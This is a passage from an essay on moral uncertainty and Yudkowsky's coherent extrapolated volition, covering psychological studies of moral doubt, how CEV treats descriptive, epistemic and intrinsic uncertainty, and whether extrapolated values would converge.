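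Still, Dana may not know what to do, and MichaelA's category of idealised value uncertainty can include this. One form of it is not knowing which consistent set of values comes closest to a person's present, inconsistent ones, and Dana can be uncertain about that. Whether a conflict counts as uncertainty therefore depends on what she is asking. She knows what she values, but she may not know how she would reconcile her values, and there may be no fact about it.

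The table matches these schemes to Sotala's kinds. The matches are approximate, since several of the categories overlap.

| Sotala's kind | Commenter's underlying state | *Value uncertainty* | Gloor's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | None, since it is only a feeling | Present value uncertainty | None |
| Epistemic | More information needed | Informational, and part of idealised, value uncertainty | Uncertainty about idealized values |
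| Intrinsic | Two or more systems give different answers | Value conflict, which is not uncertainty about one's values | Under-defined values, if reflection would not end the conflict |
| No equivalent | No answer at all | Predictive value uncertainty | Metaethical uncertainty |

Sotala suspected that his categories did not match the real divisions very well, and the comparison supports him. Descriptive uncertainty depends on how well a person knows her own mind, epistemic uncertainty on how she would respond to information she lacks, and intrinsic uncertainty on whether her values fit together. Since a person can have all three at once, the categories work better as separate questions to ask about a doubt than as labels to choose between.

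*Value uncertainty* also warns that people may pretend to be uncertain. For example, Eric is sure of his values and wants you to share them, but he pretends to be open to changing his mind so that you will be more willing to change yours. The uncertainty a person expresses can therefore differ from the uncertainty she feels, which can also differ from her underlying state.

### Do people separate doubts about facts from doubts about values?

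Philosophers' distinctions might not correspond to anything in ordinary people's minds. Theisen and Markus Germar tested the most basic one, between moral doubt that comes from missing facts and moral doubt that remains when the facts are known. They wrote about 40 statements describing one or the other, asked nine philosophers who had published on the subject to rate them, and interviewed ten non-philosophers to check that the statements were clear.

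In the first experiment, 265 people each described an action from their own lives and rated how well the statements fitted their doubts about it. The instructions suggested cases such as a friend who visits family despite the risk of infecting them with a virus. The researchers then looked for groups of statements that the same person tended to rate similarly, and found three reliable groups. Two were about facts, one covering missing information and the other unclear consequences. The third was about values and included statements such as "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action".

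The second experiment tested whether changing a situation would change the matching kind of doubt. Each of 402 participants judged eight invented cases, half about an oil ship in distress and half about a company facing public criticism. In the simplest company case, one climate policy was 45% effective and the other 15%. The researchers created doubt about facts by making one policy's effectiveness questionable, and doubt about values by making participants choose between protecting the climate and protecting workers.

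The same groups of statements appeared again, and each change had its largest effect on the kind of doubt it was meant to produce. But factual and moral doubt correlated at 0.78, and each change also raised the other kind somewhat. Much of this overlap came from how unsure people were in general. Once the researchers allowed for that, the score for factual doubt responded almost entirely to missing facts. The score for moral doubt responded mainly to conflicts of value, though missing facts still raised it a little.

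This is good evidence that people can tell the two apart. It gives less support to Sotala's finer division. Most statements in the values group were about conflict, but the group also included doubt about how to apply one's moral views to a particular case, which is closer to descriptive uncertainty. Conflict and this kind of doubt did not form separate groups, perhaps because people don't distinguish them, or because the researchers were not trying to separate them and had too few suitable statements.

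### What do people think they are unsure about?

Theisen then asked what ordinary people take moral uncertainty to be about. He recruited participants mainly through German university mailing lists and analysed answers from 182 people in one experiment and 183 in another. Participants imagined someone who was unsure about a moral question, such as whether it is morally acceptable for a state to limit immigration, and chose the most appropriate interpretation of that person's uncertainty.

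For moral issues in the first experiment, 35% of answers were that the person had conflicting feelings or attitudes. Another 23% were that she didn't know her own opinion, 22% that she didn't know which answer her society considered correct, and 20% that she didn't know the objectively correct answer.

The option about conflicting feelings may have been too attractive, since someone who doesn't know an objective fact can also have mixed feelings. In the second experiment, Theisen therefore added a statement to that option saying that the uncertainty was not about which answer was correct. The option's share of responses fell to 17%. Uncertainty about one's own opinion rose to 38% and uncertainty about the standards of one's culture to 34%, while only 12% of responses referred to an objectively correct answer.

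Most answers did not fit the realist view. People who gave realist answers to separate questions about the nature of morality were more likely to interpret uncertainty as ignorance of an objective fact, but the link was only moderate.

Theisen considers whether some participants were thinking about ordinary facts, such as the effects of limiting immigration. This would have made the objective option more popular, so it can't explain why so few people chose it. The samples were young (average ages 25 and 29) and well educated, so the results may not hold for other groups, and they don't show whether realism is true.

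One result from the earlier experiments seems to point the other way. When Theisen and Germar asked people about their own doubts, moral uncertainty was more closely associated with being unsure that their attitude was correct than with being unclear what their attitude was. But by "correct", people could have meant correct by the standards of their society or by their own deeper values, rather than objectively correct.

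Participants also said how they would try to reduce their own uncertainty. In the second experiment, the most common answer on moral issues was to reflect on their own views (36%), followed by listening to experts, for instance from science or philosophy (33%), listening to opinions from society (19%) and following intuition (9%). Only 3% of answers were that the uncertainty could not be deliberately reduced.

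Some people who thought moral truth depends on the individual also chose expert advice. This can be consistent with their view, because hearing a philosopher's arguments may help someone work out what she herself thinks. But none of Theisen's interpretations mentioned what the person would think if she knew more or reflected for longer. Participants who understood moral uncertainty that way had to choose something else, so the results can't show how common that understanding is.

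## How does coherent extrapolated volition treat each kind?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based on what people would think if they knew more and reflected for longer, the idea missing from Theisen's options. Yudkowsky defines it as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The definition limits the system to places where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes agree. People's wishes also determine how the system extrapolates and interprets those wishes.

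Eight years later, Sotala linked this sentence's "knew more, thought faster" to epistemic moral uncertainty and its "had grown up farther together" to intrinsic moral uncertainty. He called descriptive uncertainty the classic question for friendly AI but did not link it to any clause.

### Reading Fred's mind

The system has to deal with descriptive uncertainty before any of the clauses can apply. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is what he asks for, from his volition, which is what he wants in the deeper sense. The system can't observe volition directly, so it needs a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". The procedure starts with a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind. It adds other things the system knows, such as where the diamond is, and produces an account of what Fred wants.

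Fred never has to describe his own values, so his descriptive uncertainty does no harm unless the system shares it. This is close to Sotala's suggestion of extracting the machinery that produced our values. Asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said he was thinking of a detailed model of each mind. Ideally, new knowledge would be inserted into your mind, you would think for a year, and your opinion would be checked after fifty years of growing up. The system would try to predict the result without doing any of this to you.

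The method avoids part of the difficulty of telling people's values from their mistakes. A system that can predict how Petra would develop can find out what a better-informed Petra would think of her free evenings, so it doesn't have to decide at the start whether they are something she values or a lapse. But to add new knowledge to a model of her mind, the system has to know which parts of the model are beliefs, and these aren't labeled in the brain. Yudkowsky also warns that calling a procedure a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't make it one, since someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

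In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a LessWrong page last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky has people also learn about themselves during the extrapolation. He imagines someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks she wants this out of the goodness of her heart. If she could see a printout of her emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and she would change her mind. She has to learn about her motives herself, even if the system already knows them, because an accurate description of her values would change what she wants. Resolving her descriptive uncertainty therefore also answers Sotala's epistemic question, whether she would reconsider her values if she knew more.

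### Knowing more and thinking faster

Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the diamond, and chose box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it. If he had known where it was, he would have chosen box B.

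These explanations agree about Fred, but they can disagree about other people. Vera would later be glad she spent the year with the growers, even though the trip is a mistake by her present values. The diamond case doesn't show which test we should use when an experience both informs a person and changes her.

Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" by imagining that you want to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If you thought for another week, you would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. You would not have learned any new fact about the world, so this resembles the case of the woman who has never connected her views about dogs and pigs. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking better, for example with more neurons.

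Sotala was right to link these two clauses to epistemic uncertainty. However, both cases are about means, since Fred wants a diamond and you want a banana throughout. The cases make it plausible that more knowledge and thought would correct people's derived wishes, but they don't show what would happen to basic values.

The later page also has a case closer to morality, in which someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations in the long run could change his mind. The system then has to determine which talks should count. A companion page on LessWrong, which presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means, distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as a hypothetical pattern of rotating spirals that hacks your brain. According to that page, the system should draw this distinction by standards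 we would endorse. This would exclude the spirals, and probably the brilliant salesman, but only if people's standards are good enough to detect him.

### Why does Fred want to kill Steve?

Yudkowsky illustrates the phrase "were more the people we wished we were" with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but if we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. If we extrapolate him, he learns that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred becomes stronger. With less hatred, he would reject his plan and be horrified that he had made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

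This case involves all three kinds of moral uncertainty, or at least the conditions that produce them. Fred has misdescribed his own motive. He has a false belief about celestial beings, and the system has to check whether his wish depends on it. His hatred also conflicts with his moral beliefs, and the system resolves this conflict in favour of the side he wants to win.

Sotala thought a solution to intrinsic uncertainty required that last step, because it favours one part of the mind over another. But it works for Fred only because he already has a view about which part should win. Ines does not wish she cared less about fish or about her family. If the system made her more the person she wished she were, she might care more about both and be just as torn.

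Yudkowsky recognises that this clause can make someone harder to predict. If a person is unsure what kind of person she wants to be, the doubt may affect hundreds or millions of her other decisions. The clause can also make someone easier to predict. A person who can't choose between two American cities might predictably settle in Australia if she were kinder.

The clause also depends on people wishing for changes that would really make them better. Suppose Fred lives by a code of honour that requires him to kill Steve for an insult. He holds back out of pity, but he is ashamed of his pity and wishes he were harder. Taken alone, the clause would favour the killing, though Fred might give up the code if he knew more, and the wishes of other people, including Steve, would count against the killing. On the later page, Yudkowsky includes greater self-control in the extrapolation and acknowledges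 that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

The seventh clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", involves a similar choice about individual desires. The system checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out his volition. It would presumably leave out his hatred because he would not want it to count.

The system has to start with the present Fred, because it would already need a definition of wisdom to identify the wisest possible Fred. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a nonsense word: you can't ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. The system can work out how the present Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then what that wiser Fred would choose, and so on, while tracking how far it has moved from the present Fred.

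### Does growing up together help Ines?

Sotala read the phrase "had grown up farther together" as an attempt to model some of the social influences on our moral intuitions, and he thought this would help resolve intrinsic conflicts. The first half of this reading matches Yudkowsky's explanation. Yudkowsky argued that the system should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably affect one another, so leaving this out would make the extrapolation less accurate. It would also miss social influences that make people nicer.

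Sotala added the second half, since Yudkowsky's explanation of the clause doesn't mention conflicts within a person. It could still be true. If Ines spent another thirty years among people who cared about fish and people who fished for a living, she might realize which of her values mattered more to her. But if her conclusion depended on whether she listened to her cousin or her uncle, social influence would resolve her conflict, but not necessarily in the right way.

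The system would also have to choose among social influences. Yudkowsky suggests that it may judge some of them not worth extrapolating, and that it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. It needs a standard for these judgements, and the obvious one is what people wish they were like. The same standard decided Fred's case, so "were more the people we wished we were" fits intrinsic conflict better than the clause Sotala chose. Growing up together may help someone like Ines form a view about which of her values should win, but that view counts because of the clause about the people we wished we were.

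It is less clear that CEV allows Sotala's other remedy, changing the person herself. According to the theory on LessWrong's companion page, what is right for someone is the result of extrapolating the mind she has now, so taking a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. Likewise, neither of Ines's pills could settle whether it is right for her to eat fish now, although an extrapolated Ines might decide that she wanted one of them.

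If Ines remains torn after all four changes, the system has no further way to find her answer. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He thinks there is probably no grand theory that answers every moral question, so people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He adds that they can't leave this to their volitions if asking their volitions is the only method they know. CEV would therefore leave some intrinsic conflicts for people to settle themselves, which is similar to Chang's view that a person can commit to one of two options on a par.

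### Spread, muddle and distance

To recognise such cases, the system needs to measure how well the extrapolation has gone. Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition is spread over two possibilities, wanting it and not wanting it. The cause may be quantum randomness, a fact unavailable to the system, or a calculation too hard for it.

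Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, and if you didn't get one you would complain that you had wanted it. Your reaction is perfectly predictable, so it involves no spread, but nobody can satisfy you. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, but was still indignant when box A turned out to be empty.

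Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the wish. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to her only after a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky puts Fred's wish not to kill Steve at a medium distance, though he thinks it would count as short if people routinely modified themselves.

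The table applies these measures to different versions of Ines.

| What the extrapolation shows | Spread | Muddle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain, and she would stop eating them if she knew | Low | Low | Short |
| She would stop if fish feel pain, but the system can't find out whether they do | High | Low | Short either way |
| The model of her mind is too crude to predict what she would want | High | Unknown | Unknown |
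| She would feel guilty if she ate the fish and resentful if she refused it | Low | High | Short |
| She would be content with either choice, and which one she made would depend on whom she talked to first | High | Low | Short or medium |
| After decades of learning, she would certainly hold a view that she can't understand now | Low | Low | Long |

Muddle comes closest to intrinsic conflict, since the guilty and resentful Ines can't avoid wronging something she cares about. But it doesn't cover the Ines who would be content either way, whose values Gloor would call under-defined. Her conflict is just as real today, and no further fact would settle it, yet it appears in the extrapolation as spread.

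A high spread can therefore mean that the system knows too little about fish, that it knows too little about Ines, or that there is nothing definite to know. Better biology would help in the first case, and a better model of her mind would help in the second. In the third, the system would have to wait for her to decide. Yudkowsky names several causes of spread, but the measure does not separate them.

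Distance affects how much the system should trust its own answer, though it is not itself a kind of uncertainty. Yudkowsky is much stricter about distance for people than for machines. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such extrapolation and have evolved a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good".

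### How much agreement is enough?

The system acts on humanity's wishes, so it also has to combine the wishes of people who disagree. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a wish gains weight as more people share it and as they hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and it loses weight as more people oppose it. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if the system multiplied each group's share by the strength of its preference, and the strengths were 1 for the 60% and 7 for the 10%, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60.

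Muddled opposition also counts for less. This makes sense for someone whose wishes nobody could satisfy, but it is uncomfortable in a case like Ines's. She has thought hard about both fish and fishing families and is torn, while her neighbour has never doubted that fish don't matter. The neighbour would have more influence over fishing because his views are more settled.

The system should also require less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Greater distance, muddle and spread all weaken the case for bringing something about faster than they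 weaken the case for preventing something.

A "no" can be well founded even when the person knows very little. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from imaginary islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could say how to write the code for a friendly AI, and different possible futures for him would produce different code. But he already would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

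It can be hard to say which answer is the "no". A ban on fishing would prevent something, but it would also push Ines's brothers into a different way of life. Yudkowsky's rule partly deals with this because the agreement it requires depends on how many futures an action rules out. A complete ban rules out a great many, so it would require much more agreement than preventing one especially cruel way of killing fish.

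Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. In a comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the system should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. The name is often misread as a claim that everyone's extrapolated wishes will agree. If reflection could lead to several stable outcomes, the system should keep acceptable routes to them open and not choose among them.

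Yudkowsky adds that when spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess. It should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. A programmer could supply a missing fact about fish or repair a faulty model of Ines's mind. But if Ines and millions of others are undecided, a programmer who answered for them would be imposing his own values.

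Humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case, Yudkowsky would let the system try only a few other plausible definitions of "want", for instance by extrapolating farther or asking its questions in a different order, and it would have to stop at the first acceptable one. If none gave a coherent answer, the system should fail, because a forced answer would no longer show what humanity wants.

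### What did Yudkowsky change later?

The 2004 essay itself contains the first revision. Yudkowsky had always meant CEV to be a starting point. The programmers would write a procedure good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer, and the preferred procedure could then replace the original, even if it did not extrapolate anyone's wishes at all. The eighth clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", refers to this ability of the system to rewrite itself.

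While he was finishing the essay, he saw that this conflicted with his rules about agreement. If every change needs broad agreement, so does a change to the rule that requires it, and people might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore made the rules about coherence and influence optional, to be included in the starting procedure only if they don't make it too hard to revise. This weakens the protection they offered, since a strong enough majority might rewrite the procedure without a compromise. He left the old rules in the text to show that he was still working on the problem, and said that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

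Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the goal of coherent extrapolated volition as combining humanity's possible "reflective equilibria", the stable views people might reach after adjusting their beliefs and values to fit one another. The AI would then replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support across them. This keeps the uncertainty about where reflection would end, since the system considers many possible endpoints rather than assuming one.

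The page last updated in 2023 keeps the basic idea, but Yudkowsky now thinks CEV is far too difficult for the first very capable AI that anyone builds. He thinks that AI should have a limited task, and that people could agree to attempt CEV with their second. The page's short definition includes more knowledge, faster thinking, and better self-knowledge and self-control, but it omits growing up together, the clause that Sotala linked to intrinsic conflict.

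Yudkowsky also keeps the principle that a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. He expects that a small group who strongly opposed hurting animals could prevent it, because few people would gain much from it in a world with a superintelligence. He connects this with Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each moral theory has limited influence, and more of that influence can go to the decisions that matter most under the theory.

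In a note added in 2023, he conceded that this model can go badly wrong. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that, in Bostrom's version, negotiations start from what would happen if a randomly chosen participant became dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. For everyone else, a random dictator would then be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better to give the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

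He also became more willing to check the result. In 2004, he considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worried that this would give people of an earlier time a veto over the future, since even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The later page keeps a version of the judge and adds a second check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could reject humanity's result. The system would then try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes rejected that result too, the system would shut down.

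The page addresses conflict within one person most directly through an example about pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no topping is her favourite. Yudkowsky suggests that the system could offer her all three at once and see which she picks, or work out which she would enjoy most. It could also predict what she would ask for if she understood that her preferences were circular. If her answer depended heavily on how someone explained the circularity to her, the system could fall back on another method, such as letting her choose her own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

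This seems a sensible way to treat someone whose conflict affects only herself. The system could let Ines choose her own dinner too, but it would still have to decide whether to protect the fish from her brothers.

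## Would extrapolated values converge?

Letting someone choose her own pizza works because nobody else has to eat it. Fishing affects Ines, her brothers, her neighbour and the fish, so a system that has to decide about it needs an answer that doesn't depend on whom it asks or how it asks. CEV gives such an answer only where extrapolated wishes agree. Where they conflict, Yudkowsky wants the system to keep options open, which leaves the conflict unresolved.

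Extrapolated values could fail to converge in two ways. Ines might reach different values depending on how she happened to reflect, in which case extrapolation could not show which of her values should take priority. Or she might reach the same view every time while her neighbour consistently reached the opposite one. Extrapolation would then resolve Ines's own conflict, but it still wouldn't determine what the system should do about fishing.

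### Which version of Ines should decide?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Gloor quotes in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, examines the view that a person's idealized values determine what is valuable for her. He finds the view appealing but doubts that it provides an authoritative standard, because of problems he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

He starts with a robot whose goal, making as many paperclips as possible, is written in one line of its program. We could make the robot much smarter and better informed, then check that the line was still there. People have no such line, and their values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits, so nobody can hold the values fixed while improving everything else. Idealization is supposed to turn these values into a goal as definite as the robot's, but different ways of idealizing may produce different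 goals.

Giving a person full information might change their values in ways they would now reject. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, yet turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Ines is an altruist and knows it would do the same to her. A fully informed Ines would have read it and would be glad she had, whereas the present Ines might call it brainwashing. On this view of value, we can't compare extrapolation methods as we could scientific ones, by seeing which gets the right answer more often, because there is no right answer until someone has picked the method.

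Full information might also require a mind very unlike hers. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, can't explain why, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

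We could let Ines choose the method herself, as Yudkowsky does when he starts from the present Fred's idea of wisdom. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about fish. This approach also treats her opinions about method as infallible, when she might reasonably reject a method because it implied that she should stop caring about her brothers. If we use the method that an idealized Ines would choose, we first have to know how to idealize her. Yudkowsky illustrated this circularity with the word "flongy". Requiring that a method lead her to approve of that same method doesn't help much either, because successful brainwashing does that too.

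These arguments make it hard to believe that one procedure is uniquely correct, but reasonable procedures might still agree about most things. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting himself to either now would be a mistake. Whether the same is true of eating fish depends on how much Ines's conclusions would vary between procedures in practice.

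### Could anyone be fully informed?

Philosophers had raised a related problem for theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objects that nobody could compare all the lives open to her from a single point of view. To judge a life fairly, she would have to know what it is like from the inside. Some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, so she could not experience them properly after living the others. Ines, for example, can't find out what it is like to fish for a living without ever having doubted it.

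She might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that she could make sense of so many lives at once, or that we should trust her judgement if she could. She might also look back on an ordinary human life as we would look on life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her former self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. A cautious person and a reckless one see different things in the same life, and nobody can be fully both. Even if some being could take in every perspective, Ines might not recognise it as entitled to speak for her.

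The worry about contempt for ordinary lives has a fairly good reply. Peter Railton had already proposed asking the informed self what she would want if she were about to return to her uninformed position. She may find fishing dull by her new standards and still see that it suits the person she will become. This doesn't answer Rosati, because it assumes the informed self is a good judge of what suits Ines.

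A better reply to both is to ask for less than full information. One version of Ines could live as a fisherwoman and another as an animal rescuer, and each could report to the present Ines. Carlsmith often imagines a similarly modest adviser, a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere and see how his actions affect people but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it more because it is still recognisably him. However, some mistakes may remain, and if the reports conflict, someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

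### The choices inside a reflection procedure

Gloor describes what good conditions for reflection might look like. Ines could stay in a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries not to push her towards any view. Copies of her could live through experiments in virtual reality, for instance to learn what she would value if she had read different philosophers first or grown up in a different family. She would still have to decide how to use the adviser and the experiments.

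If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may affect her conclusions. If she invites her brothers, her sympathy for them may lead her to judge fishing more leniently. If she has her mind enhanced, she has to ask whether she would trust the judgement of the person she became. The adviser has to choose words for each argument, and the wording may influence her.

Even the calm of the house could change the result. Gloor points out that people often commit to a moral cause because it feels urgent. With the outside world paused, no fish would be dying while Ines thought about them, so she might be less inclined to devote her life to saving them. He leaves open whether this would be a good change. He also cites Wei Dai's observation that people ordinarily deliberate while competing for status and allies. Without competition, they might think more carefully, or they might adopt values that could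 never motivate them in everyday life.

Ines also has to decide when to stop reflecting. Gloor contrasts open-minded reflection, which means putting off forming convictions in order to learn more, with conservative reflection, which means protecting the convictions one already has. If there are moral truths, Ines should form her convictions once she can see them. Otherwise that moment may never come, and she could keep waiting for an answer to stand out.

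Gloor argues that if she is qualified to make these judgements about procedure, she may be equally qualified to form some moral convictions now. She has had far more practice thinking about her family than designing experiments on copies of herself. This is a good argument against deferring entirely to reflection, but an early conviction can stop someone from looking for evidence against it, whereas she can check her choice of whom to reflect with by running the reflection again with different people. Gloor himself recommends staying at least moderately open-minded.

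### How the order of arguments could decide

In one of Gloor's examples, a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings her views into balance. A simplified version of this model shows how Ines could reach opposite conclusions from the same arguments.

Suppose she will encounter two principles. One is that equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it. The other is that people may put their family's way of life before the interests of outsiders, including animals. Each starts with a strength of 5 for her. When she accepts a principle and adjusts her other views to fit it, its strength rises by 2. If a new principle conflicts with it, she keeps the stronger one, whose strength rises by another 2, and restricts the weaker one so that it no longer applies to fish.

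| | Suffering first | Family first |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts one principle | Suffering rises to 7 | Family rises to 7 |
| She encounters the other | Suffering wins, 7 to 5 | Family wins, 7 to 5 |
| She adjusts her views again | Suffering rises to 9 | Family rises to 9 |
| Her conclusion about eating fish | It is wrong | It is permissible |

Both versions of Ines have heard all the arguments, and neither has made a mistake by her own standards. Their views are also stable, because a new argument that added 3 points to the losing principle would raise it only to 8, which is not enough for it to win.

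The order matters because the principles started close together. If suffering had started at 8, it would have outweighed family in either order, since family could only have reached 7 before Ines compared the two. More time to think would not necessarily help. If Ines had balanced her views three times before she encountered the second principle, the first would have gained 6 points, enough to outweigh a second principle that started almost 6 points higher.

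We could show Ines both outcomes. If she decided that the head start was a bias and removed it, neither principle would have an advantage and she would be as torn as before. If she saw it as a commitment that had deepened over time, as a friendship does, both outcomes would look legitimate to her.

### Are experts' moral judgements affected by order?

Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers who studied the ethics classes, had earlier worked with the psychologist Fiery Cushman to test whether the order in which philosophers see moral cases affects their judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they varied the order of cases shown to several hundred professional philosophers and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people either by diverting the trolley towards one person or by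 pushing someone into its path.

People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad. The order effects were about as large for the philosophers as for everyone else. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which many of them would have studied.

Their second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested some obvious explanations for these effects. The researchers made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

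This is strong evidence that ordinary philosophical training doesn't protect people from order effects, at least in cases like these. It is much weaker evidence about ideal reflection. Pausing during a survey is very different from thinking for years, and participants couldn't compare their answers with those they would have given in the other order. The effects were also measured between groups, so many individuals might have given the same answers in either order. An idealized philosopher could notice and correct the inconsistency, but like Ines, she would still have to decide which of the two answers to keep.

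### Would ideal reflection still leave something to choose?

Carlsmith's remaining problem, passivity, would arise even if Ines had full information. Suppose she believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Since she already has it, this means she should do whatever she decides to do, which doesn't help her decide.

The problem is less severe if the theory appeals to what she would want, because a desire can arise without a decision. A well-informed Ines might find that she no longer wanted to eat fish. But if she still had conflicting desires, she would have to choose between them, and trying to imitate a wiser self would not settle the choice.

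Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values and can't leave this to reflection. He would treat his idealized selves as advisers. A friend was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. He takes the contrast between passive and active ethics from Chang, and his conclusion resembles her account of commitment.

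This limits how far CEV can rely on predicting Ines's choice. If she would choose the same way in nearly every run, she might reasonably accept the prediction. If her choice varied between runs, acting on the more frequent one would be a further decision that she had not made.

### Would Ines and her neighbour end up agreeing?

We have several reasons to hope that different people's extrapolated values would converge. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. People in very different cultures already value health, prosperity and freedom, and over the last few centuries much of the world has moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women.

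In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse find these arguments mostly unconvincing. People agree about health partly because it is useful for almost any purpose. As technology gives them more control, they can pursue what they value for its own sake, and their aims may then diverge. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible might favour undifferentiated bliss, which would satisfy hardly any of the preferences that someone else thinks matter.

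People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the Mormon Church stopped endorsing polygamy after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that some of the wider convergence on liberal values has similar causes, or happened because those values suited industrial economies. Neither cause would necessarily persist in a very different future.

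They also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres can't end up more than twenty metres apart, but if they each walk a hundred miles, they may be very far apart. This comparison assumes that nothing draws them towards the same place. If reflection were like walking downhill into a valley, a longer walk would bring them closer together. So the comparison shows why present agreement is weak evidence of convergence, but it isn't evidence against convergence.

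MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, the right view might seem so strange that people would not want to act on it even after learning that it was right. If there are none, they see no reason why people with different starting points and different methods of reflection should agree on every detail. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree about which experiences were the most pleasant, including experiences no human has had.

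I find this persuasive as an argument against expecting complete agreement. But MacAskill and Moorhouse ask for a great deal of agreement, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. Ines and her neighbour could disagree about the ideal future and still agree, after reflection, that one method of killing fish is needlessly cruel, and CEV could act on that agreement.

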